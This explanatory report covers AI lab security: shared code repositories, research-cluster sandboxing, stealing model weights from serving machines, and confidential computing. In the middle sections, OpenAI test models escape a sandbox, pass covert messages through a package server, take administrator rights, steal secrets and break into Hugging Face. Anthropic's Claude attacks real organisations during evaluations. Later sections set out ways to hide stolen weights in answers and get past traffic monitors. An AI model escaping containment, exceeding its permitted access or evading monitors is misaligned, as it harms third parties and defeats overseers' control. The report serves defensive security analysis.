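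An AI developer that did the same on the machines holding its weights would be much better protected, because an attacker with an administrator's password could no longer simply start a program to copy them. The malware that stole credentials from OpenAI's laptops would still have run there, but the credentials would have been less useful. The check relies on the build system, so it would have accepted a program poisoned the way Orion was. It also suits serving machines, which run a few programs for weeks, much better than research machines, where people try out new code all day.

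### One repository or many

A monorepo makes several of these defences easier. When a package is found to be poisoned, a company can find every project that uses it with one search and remove it everywhere with one change. It can also apply the same review rules to all its code. Google's engineers reported in 2016 that the company kept about two billion lines of code in a single repository, and that its full-time engineers could see more than 99 percent of the files. Google's custom storage system let it restrict access to individual files, such as those containing its most valuable algorithms.

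OpenAI keeps its monorepo on GitHub, which grants read access only to whole repositories, so anyone allowed to read one folder can copy all of them, including their history. To hide a project from most of its engineers, OpenAI has to move it to a separate repository, as OpenAI says it has done with much of its most sensitive work. Each move makes it harder to share code, because a change that affects both repositories needs two pull requests and someone has to keep the versions compatible.

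The size of OpenAI's monorepo gives it much less protection now that AI agents can search code. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a former OpenAI employee's description of a "giant monorepo" written mostly in Python. If it had 100 million lines, a figure chosen for illustration, a person reading 10,000 lines a day would need about 27 years to finish. At ten tokens per line and $3 per million input tokens, an AI model could read everything for $3,000, and an agent looking for one technique would need to read only a small part. At 40 bytes per line, the code would take up about 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth of the size of a two-terabyte weights file, so limits on outgoing data designed to protect weights might not prevent its theft.

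Engineers want their coding agents to search everything too, because agents make better changes when they can see how the rest of the system works. But if an agent has its owner's full access, anyone who takes over the owner's account, as Hacktron did, also gets that access through the agent. A company can reduce the danger by giving each agent temporary access to only the repositories it needs for a task. If the code is in a monorepo on GitHub, however, the agent still gets access to the whole monorepo.

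## Why are research clusters and test environments so hard to secure?

A developer can restrict the machines that serve customers to a few approved programs, but research machines have to run untested code. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a research environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved no spy, but OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows in unusual detail what an intruder could do from inside a developer's research systems.

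### What researchers need

Researchers often want to use a new software library on the day it comes out, so their machines need access to outside packages. They also need data from the internet, especially to train models that browse websites. Any such connection may carry other traffic too, and someone could use it to upload stolen data to a website that accepts files from visitors.

Broad permissions save time. Someone investigating a run that failed overnight can read its logs and checkpoints, and perhaps a colleague's settings, without requesting access to each. But any job running under that person's account can read them too.

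The environments also change constantly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, modify and test these environments. A network rule that was correct when written can be wrong a month later, after several seemingly unrelated changes.

A research cluster runs thousands of short jobs, and giving them all one credential is easier than issuing and cancelling one for each. Monitoring is also harder, because the jobs differ so much that there is little normal behaviour to compare them with. OpenAI called research infrastructure a "unique security challenge" in its June 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*.

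Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting the cluster from the internet would in effect require moving research teams into data centres in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the security benefits would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. The anonymous engineer complained that almost every post drew comments asking why OpenAI didn't just unplug its models. But according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the engineer also considered sandboxing a tractable problem.

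### OpenAI's containers and package server

OpenAI ran training tasks and tests in containers. A container gives a program its own files and settings but shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. Each run got a fresh container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled each container's network connections separately, so some jobs had no internet access while others could fetch web pages through a central service.

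Packages came from an internal mirror, a server running JFrog's Artifactory software. The server itself could contact outside systems, and a great many jobs could send it requests.

The test that led to the break-in, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It was therefore running two models capable of carrying out attacks in an environment designed mainly for ordinary research. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers in a version with more safeguards. The other, an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage.

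Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the AI agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI concluded that the agents had looked for answers outside the test.

### From the first signs to the break-in

The dates below come from OpenAI, which says it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

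| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training lack files they need, try to get them through the package server and start leaving one another messages there |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; an internal team notices some of this activity at about the same time |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
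| 5 July | Responders investigate an outage, discover the compromise and take the server offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |

The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own models were probably responsible.

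### The safeguards that failed

OpenAI had given many research jobs the same credential for the package server. This credential let the agents write files that others could read, so they could exchange messages without exploiting a software flaw. In June they exploited a flaw that turned this ordinary access into administrator access. Separate credentials would have made it easier to trace the activity to a particular job, though they would not have removed the flaw. A read-only credential would have prevented the first messages.

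The second weakness was the package server itself. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet, but the agent then got out through the server. The server had become part of the trusted computing base, because a serious flaw in it could defeat the isolation of every job that used it. It was also a large commercial product with flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

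The alerts failed even though responders had enough information. On 27 June, they traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. They may have thought this was harmless because a hacking test is meant to involve hacking, though OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days, until they overloaded the server and it stopped working. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message system or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

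After the July shutdown, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the requests that agents had used to become administrators. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. These repairs had some effect, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But when the tests resumed, jobs could still reach a server that could reach the internet, and within about a day agents had found another way through. OpenAI knew that its models had just taken over this server, although it could not have known about the next flaw. It removed the server from the research environment only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

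### What OpenAI changed

The technical report divides the security changes into four groups. The last column matches each group to the failure it mainly addresses.

| Group | Main measures | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Network and access protections | No direct or indirect internet connection for high-risk jobs; independent firewalls that jobs cannot reconfigure | A shared service gave jobs a route to the internet |
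| Confined execution | Virtual machines for risky code; separate network limits at the sandbox and the cluster; stricter isolation of supporting services | One compromised service let agents get around the other controls |
| Automated testing | Regular attacks by OpenAI's own models on the research environment | Repairs dealt with one known flaw at a time |
| Monitoring | More sensors and tripwires; tools for stopping a whole category of tests | Alerts did not stop the work |

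A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code running inside it has a harder time reaching a flaw in the host's kernel than code in a container does. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine.

Two layers of network control help only if they fail separately. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting past each one. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past both is 1 percent. But if both trust the same package server, an attacker who takes over that server gets past both, and the chance may be close to 10 percent.

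OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, adds that the company reduced standing privileges, which partly addresses the problem of shared credentials. The company also gave staff clearer authority to stop work. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system reports a probable violation of a critical boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. It said the wider changes had caused great cost and delay to research, including a pause in some training.

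OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its new monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the monitors with that incident in mind, and an early alert would have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

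An incident on 20 September showed that OpenAI had improved its detection much more than its ability to stop a run. A model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert soon afterwards. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand only about two and a half hours later.

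### Training without the live internet

In October OpenAI said it had removed live internet access from frontier training and most evaluations. Models now practise in what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages where they can still search, browse and use applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers and coding tools but can communicate only with other authorised agents. The offline world gives researchers much of what they wanted from the internet without a connection to it, though saved pages go out of date.

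The cluster is not fully isolated because staff need outside connections to run and monitor experiments. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept some services for measurements, logs and authentication, then had its own models attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the models found flaws in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access.

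OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models also escaped from virtual machines and found covert channels between isolated tasks. OpenAI said the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without its monitors noticing. It has since tightened its controls. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company also sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators had not verified all the repairs.

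In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says the July incident showed that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models. The post describes three barriers around research models: sandboxes that limit a model's privileges, virtual machines, and a perimeter that cuts the cluster off from the internet. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

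EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that work now pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output from frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the control is in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher's job having a working shutdown procedure. This addresses the September failure, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the order, and in June the responders never gave one.

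OpenAI did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to escape. EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's failure was simpler. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude had attacked outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that should have had no internet access. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported for Bloomberg that a configuration error had left the internet accessible in a handful of Anthropic's 141,006 evaluations. Claude mistook real organisations for part of the test. It stole infrastructure credentials and a database from one, and distributed malicious software that it used to steal credentials from another.

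The breaches went back to April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to audit its tests. With so many runs, even rare errors matter. If isolation failed in one run out of 10,000, 141,006 runs would produce about 14 failures. An automatic check that tried to reach the internet before each run, and cancelled the run if it succeeded, would probably have caught this kind of mistake. It would have required few resources and not slowed researchers noticeably.

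Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many security specialists would see the failure as "sloppy". He said cybersecurity companies routinely test dangerous tools in sandboxes and have to make sure the sandboxes work. A mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and perhaps regulatory action, he said. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, described both companies' record as negligence.

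Martin's comparison fits Anthropic's case well, because checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is routine work. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI's models found flaws that JFrog had missed, and security companies don't usually have to contain software that invents new attacks while they are testing it. But OpenAI also ignored warnings that would have been serious in any company, regardless of how clever the models were.

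Anthropic has since restricted live internet access too. InfoCom reports that the company began doing so for its newest models about two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement.

### What a human attacker could do from the same position

A spy could get a program running in a research cluster without a rogue model, by using a poisoned package, a researcher's stolen credentials or a recruited employee. The program could then attack the same services that OpenAI's agents did.

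On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from a service that stores passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They then took control of a host machine and gained administrator rights over its cluster. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. Its report describes no theft of weights, but does not specify what else the secrets could have given access to.

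An intruder could also tamper with research instead of stealing it. On 9 July agents replaced a trusted software image in the package server's storage with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it. A patient attacker might use the same access to alter the programs that train a model.

Human attackers would probably work more slowly than hundreds of agents, but they might also be harder to notice. Gallagher and colleagues cite an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that OpenAI's agents issued pointless commands and did not try to hide. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents had administrator rights, even though they caused an outage. An intelligence service would try hard not to break the server it was using. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of AI agents too, which would give a human team some of the same speed.

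Some of OpenAI's changes would hinder a spy as much as a model. Virtual machines, independent firewalls and fewer standing privileges limit what any compromised program can reach, and sensors on the machines can detect unusual activity by either. But much of the new monitoring examines the reasoning and internal activity of OpenAI's own models, which an intruder using his own tools would not generate. Control Room would not stop those tools either, because it halts only the output of models.

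Even if the models have no internet connection, researchers who work outside the data centre need a way to log in. An attacker who takes over a researcher's laptop and account can use the same route.

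## How could weights be copied off the servers that run them, and what stops it?

Serving machines are easier to lock down than research clusters, but they always hold the finished model in usable form while answering requests from strangers. A developer that encrypts its stored weights must decrypt them on these machines because GPUs can't compute with encrypted numbers at a practical speed.

### Many copies on other people's hardware

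One copy of a two-terabyte model needs at least 15 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and a popular service needs many copies. The weights stay in GPU memory while the service runs because the GPUs read them again for every token they produce.

Many of these chips are in data centres owned by a cloud company. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the developer then controls its own serving software but not the cables, switches and neighbouring machines. Weights in training change constantly and usually stay on a few closely managed clusters, but a finished model's weights never change, so an attacker who can read only a little memory at a time can come back later for the rest.

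### Flaws in serving software

Developers don't publish their serving programs, but flaws in widely used open-source ones show what can go wrong. One common flaw is unsafe data loading. Files in Python's "pickle" format can contain instructions as well as data, and a program that loads one may carry out those instructions. Machine learning tools have long used the format to store models and to pass messages between machines.

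A second kind involves internal network ports. Machines that run a model together have to exchange messages through these ports, and engineers have often left them without a password because only trusted machines were supposed to reach them. If the network settings are wrong, other machines can too.

In April 2025, version 0.8.5 of vLLM, a popular serving program, fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-32444) in its connection to Mooncake, a system for moving data between serving machines. The connection accepted pickled messages on unprotected ports, so an attacker who could reach a port could run code on the machine. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, although it affected only users who had switched on the Mooncake connection.

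Flaws in container tools are a third risk. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives programs in containers access to the GPU, and in July 2025 the security firm Wiz described a flaw in it that let a malicious container take control of the host machine (CVE-2025-23266). NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.17.8. The risk was greatest at cloud companies that run different customers' containers on one machine, because one customer could have reached another's data and models.

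Serving programs that accept pictures have to decode them, sometimes with libraries like the one that let Hacktron into OpenAI's forum in July 2026. A developer can reduce the risk to the weights by decoding uploads on machines that don't hold them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends a narrow, hardened interface between the weights and every application that uses them. With that interface in place, an intruder who broke into the chat website would still have to get through it to reach the weights.

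Customers can learn something about a model by studying its answers, even if the interface has no flaws. Researchers showed in 2024 that they could work out the final layer of some commercial models this way. An attacker can also train a new model on the answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that such copies usually perform much worse than the original, so someone who wants the full model still has to steal the file that contains its weights.

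### How long a copy takes

An intruder who has reached the weights has to get them out. The time this takes is

T = S / (c × b)

where S is the size of the model, c is the factor by which the thief can compress it, and b is the bandwidth he can use without anyone noticing. The table gives the results for a one-terabyte model.

| Unnoticed bandwidth | No compression | Compressed 10-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
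|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 116 days | 11.6 days |

Nobody is likely to stop a theft that takes 17 minutes, but the security team has a reasonable chance of stopping one that takes 11.6 days, unless the thief can compress the model.

### Compressing a stolen model

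Companies already compress their models to run them more cheaply, typically by a factor of two to four. They can't compress them much further because the compressed model has to answer quickly and well every time. A thief has to decompress the model only once and can use a lot of computing to repair it afterwards. Brown and colleagues investigated how much further a thief could therefore compress it.

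Their method divides the weights into small groups and finds a limited set of typical groups, each with its own number. It then replaces each small group with the number of the closest typical group, and repeats the process on the remaining error. Rebuilding the weights from these numbers gives a damaged model, which the thief repairs with further training. The repair takes far less training than the original model did. For the smaller of the two models below, it took 1 billion tokens, compared with the 7 trillion its makers used.

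Brown and colleagues measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives a score of about 25. Each original weight takes up 16 bits.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
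| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The best result was with the smaller model, where 14-fold compression (the paper rounds it up to 16) lowered the MMLU score by only 1.6 points. MMLU seems to understate the damage, because on ordinary web text the repaired model gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, but it had only a twentieth as much repair training, and more training might have helped.

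Brown and colleagues also claim that compression of up to 100-fold has "minimal trade-offs", and suggest that 160-fold may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not have the resources to test the rebuilt Llama model. Their measurements suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, which would matter for frontier models, but so far the evidence for compression without much loss comes from one very small model.

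### What compression does to theft time

Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who controls a serving machine and can read the decrypted weights, but can't physically attach a storage device. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so only data that looks like ordinary answers gets through. The intruder therefore opens customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them, a technique called steganography. For example, if two words would fit a sentence equally well, the choice between them can carry one bit.

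In this scenario, a 3.6-terabyte model is compressed 32-fold. The thief controls up to 200,000 accounts and can hide data in up to a tenth of each answer. The following times are based on both upper limits.

| What each customer receives in a day | No compression | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |

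The paper assumes that the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the thief each day. At that rate, the text-only theft succeeds about 0.2 percent of the time without compression and 83 percent with it. If the daily chance is 1 percent, the compressed theft succeeds only 15 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues chose 0.1 percent without data from real break-ins, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages. They left out the computing needed for compression on the hacked servers, which might reveal the thief. The smaller model would also lose at least 8 points at 32-fold compression.

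The type of output matters as much as compression. A developer that sells speech and images could generate them on separate machines, so the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text.

The study tested three changes to the weights themselves. One was to train the model to be harder to compress, but this increased its compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent, so a theft that would have taken ten days would take at most eleven. Another was to have the server regularly transform the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that standard mathematics could undo much of this transformation, although undoing it for a whole model at once was much harder than for one layer.

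The third change adds a watermark, a hidden pattern that records when and where a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Brown and colleagues consider it the most attractive of the three because it takes little compute and is fairly robust, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can't stop a theft either, though it could help a developer trace a stolen copy that turns up for sale. It wouldn't help if an intelligence service used the model in secret, because the developer couldn't inspect that copy.

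### Limits on outgoing data

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The company expects eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who controlled much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

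The limits were among more than 100 security controls that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as protection against non-state attackers. Another control is two-person authorisation for access to the weights, but an intruder who takes over the serving program doesn't need it, because the program already has permission to read the weights.

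A hard cap on total outgoing traffic limits theft even if nobody notices the intruder, whereas an alarm helps only if the theft looks unusual. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for caps built into hardware and based on the size of the model. It also suggests keeping systems that use a lot of data inside the protected area, and removing the model's private reasoning from its answers before they leave.

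The cap can be lower if customers need to receive less data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for ways to reduce that amount in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. If sender and receiver both have the same small language model, the sender can transmit only what that model would not have predicted. Using small models adapted to different subjects reduced chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of their encoded size, half the size achieved with an unadapted model. For competition mathematics problems, asking the large model to shorten its answers before compressing them brought the figure below 4 percent.

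The method in the title goes much further. A small model attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own work, and only the large model's ten answers leave the data centre. On problems that the large model could solve and the small one couldn't, this let the small model correct 23 to 72 percent of its failures on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. But in most tests the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from checking its work again. The large model was also given the correct answers, which it would not have in real use. Customers of such a service would get a much weaker model than the large one.

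Ordinary text compression is more practical, but the thief can compress the weights too. Suppose a developer reduces its daily traffic from 1,000 gigabytes to 100. A thief who could use all of that traffic would need ten days to copy a one-terabyte model, or 17 hours if he compressed the model 14-fold. He probably couldn't use all of it, because then no customer would get an answer. The developer can slow the theft more by reducing the share of each answer that a thief can use.

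### Checking the answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to detect weights hidden in a model's answers. The serving program writes an answer by calculating a probability for each possible next token and using a random number to choose one. All the random numbers come from a single starting value, the seed, so a separate, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choices. The trusted server does this for a random sample of answers and compares its tokens with the originals. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and those won't match.

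The check uses less computing than generating the answer, because the model can process a finished text in one pass instead of one token at a time. The match is not perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling at once. This affected about 2 percent of tokens in the tests, and an intruder can still hide data in those tokens because either choice looks legitimate.

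On a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the amount of data that could be hidden in the answers to less than 0.5 percent of what they could otherwise carry. Leaking a one-terabyte model from a data centre that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take about a day without the check and more than 200 days with it. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. The difference would matter a great deal to a security team investigating alarms from billions of tokens.

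The 200-day estimate also assumes that nobody can compress the weights. With 14-fold compression, the theft would take about two weeks in the worst case, where the thief collects every answer that leaves the data centre. If he received only 0.2 percent of them, roughly the share that Brown and colleagues allow, it would take almost 20 years even with compression. Checking answers is therefore a strong defence against a thief who has to rely on fake customer accounts.

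The method is much weaker against an intruder who has another way to get the weights out. It depends on the intruder being unable to send signals through the timing of answers, upload the weights through an engineer's laptop or steal the hardware. The intruder must also be unable to reach the server that does the checking or the logs it uses.

### Scrambling the memory

Someone who taps the hardware in a rented data centre can bypass all the limits on the developer's own network. CloakLM addresses this case. It assumes that the attacker can read raw GPU memory, or the traffic between a machine's processor and its GPUs, but has not broken into the serving software. The copied bytes don't come with labels showing which part of the model they belong to, but the attacker normally doesn't need them, because serving programs store the weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, in a predictable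 order.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in two-megabyte blocks. A one-terabyte model would have about 500,000 such blocks. The serving program keeps a list of where the blocks are, so it runs as before. CloakLM also fills the connection between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes.

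Jain and colleagues tried to rebuild models from copied memory by testing different orders of the pieces. They recovered up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not recover even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. They measured no slowdown in answering requests if the program reshuffled the memory no more than about once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Loading took 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds longer for one with 30 billion, and each shuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds.

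The overhead is low enough that a developer renting hardware has little reason not to use something like this. The protection is harder to judge. Eight hours is very little time for a state, which could copy the scrambled memory and work on it for months. It might also use patterns in the weights to work out which blocks belong together, and Jain and colleagues tested only existing attacks. They say they want to make theft more expensive and do not claim to keep the weights secret. CloakLM does not protect against an intruder who controls the serving machine, because he can read the list.

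### Thieves who wait or take a disk

A patient thief can copy slowly enough to avoid alarms, and a thief who takes a disk doesn't use the network at all.

| Defence | Slow copying by an intruder on the serving machine | Theft of a disk |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for unusual traffic | Fail if he stays below the threshold | No effect |
| Hard cap on traffic | Sets a minimum time | No effect |
| Checking answers | Greatly slows copying through answers | No effect |
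| Two-person authorisation | No effect if the serving program can read the weights | Helps if it also protects the decryption key |
| Memory scrambling | No effect | No effect |

Models become less valuable to a thief as they go out of date, so a developer that replaces its models every year only needs to make a theft take longer than a year. For a one-terabyte model compressed 14-fold, the developer must keep the total outflow from all the sites that run it below about 2 kilobytes a second. An intruder in ten data centres could copy a different tenth of the weights from each, so a cap that is safe for one site may be ten times too high when applied to each of the ten.

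Encryption is the main protection for weights stored on disk. Serving machines often keep a copy of the weights on local disks so that they can restart quickly, and an encrypted copy is useless to a thief if the key is stored elsewhere. But a machine that restarts automatically must get the key without human help. Someone who steals the whole machine may be able to use its credentials to get the key too, so the system that hands out keys should refuse requests from outside the data centre. None of this stops an administrator who can read the memory of a running machine, where the weights are already decrypted.

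## Can hardware keep weights secret from the people who run the machines?

Confidential computing is a set of processor features meant to stop even an administrator from reading the weights in a running machine's memory. The features protect data while a program is using it, inside a part of the machine called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### From a locked file to a running model

Suppose a developer rents GPUs from a cloud company and doesn't want that company's staff to see its weights. The developer stores the encrypted weights in the company's data centre and keeps the decryption key on its own server.

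When the rented machine starts, its processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads into the TEE. The processor puts the measurement into a short statement, called an attestation, and signs it with the chip's own secret key. The chip maker has certified the key, so anyone can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip.

The machine sends the attestation to the developer's key server. The server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of programs the developer has approved. It also checks that the attestation contains a random number the server has just sent, so an attacker can't reuse an old attestation. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can read, and the program inside decrypts the weights.

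From then on, the processor encrypts whatever the program writes to main memory, using a key that the machine's operating system never gets. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. If they add a few lines to the serving program to copy the weights, the measurement changes and the key server refuses the next request.

The weights also have to reach the GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how they are protected on a server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine. Each GPU starts in a confidential mode and supplies its own attestation, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the processors and the GPUs, and among the GPUs.

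### What the developer still has to trust

The cloud company's administrators and their operating system are no longer part of the trusted computing base. The chip maker still is, because it certifies keys and could certify a false one, perhaps on a government's orders.

The protection also depends on the chip's firmware. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used a weak hash to check updates to their microcode, the lowest layer of instructions in a chip. An attacker could load malicious microcode on machines protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. The same timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying encrypted data, without breaking the encryption.

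The developer also has to trust its own approved software, because an attestation identifies a program without showing that it is safe. A serving program with a flaw like the one in vLLM would still pass attestation, and an intruder who exploited the flaw would be inside the TEE with the weights. The developer therefore still needs to limit outgoing data.

Someone also has to decide which programs go on the list, and an insider who can add a measurement to it can approve a program that copies the weights. This is still an improvement, because a developer can watch the few people who control one list much more closely than all the administrators of a rented data centre. The developer can also require two of those few people to approve each change.

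### What it costs in speed

Published measurements of the cost range from almost nothing to more than a third of a machine's output.

| Hardware and task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four or eight B200s, tuned software, mostly long answers | 1.5–3% |
| One B200, standard software | 35–39% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| One H100, answering requests | 15–17% less output |
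| One H100, repeatedly swapping models | 31–41% less output |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who ran the same tasks on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. They found that the GPU did arithmetic equally fast in both modes and that the delay came from communication. The processor sends the GPU many small commands, and each took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test that imitated one step of a language model, the processor sent 181 commands and the step took 2.4 times as long. When the processor sent the whole step as one prepared package, it took only 4 percent longer. The 181 delays add up to only about 60 percent of the extra time in the slow version, so they don't fully explain the slowdown.

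Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the slowdown looks small. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger slowdown, measured at Anonym, a part of the software maker Mozilla, on an older GPU rented from Google. The first token took 22 to 28 percent longer to arrive. The paper gives the loss of output as 17.7 and 21.1 percent for the two models tested, but it divides the loss by the lower, confidential output, so these figures are actually the extra capacity needed to make up the loss. A service with 10,000 GPUs would need about 2,100 more at the higher figure, compared with 300 at the 3 percent that Asad and Grunseid measured.

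The last row of the table comes from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which describes tests that repeatedly loaded different models onto one GPU. Each model has to pass through the encrypted link when it is loaded. A developer that keeps one large model in memory for weeks would hardly notice the overhead this adds.

These results don't directly show the overhead for a frontier model. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a two-terabyte model would have to run on more GPUs than Asad and Grunseid tested. If it ran across several machines, the traffic between them would also need protection, and the study did not measure the overhead of protecting it.

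Confidential mode also restricts engineers' use of precise timers and turns off detailed GPU profiling, because both could leak protected data. *AI Security Priorities* lists similar obstacles to wider use, including a shortage of monitoring tools that work within the protected environment and uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without seeing inside it. These limits are a nuisance on serving machines, but they would slow researchers far more than the percentages indicate.

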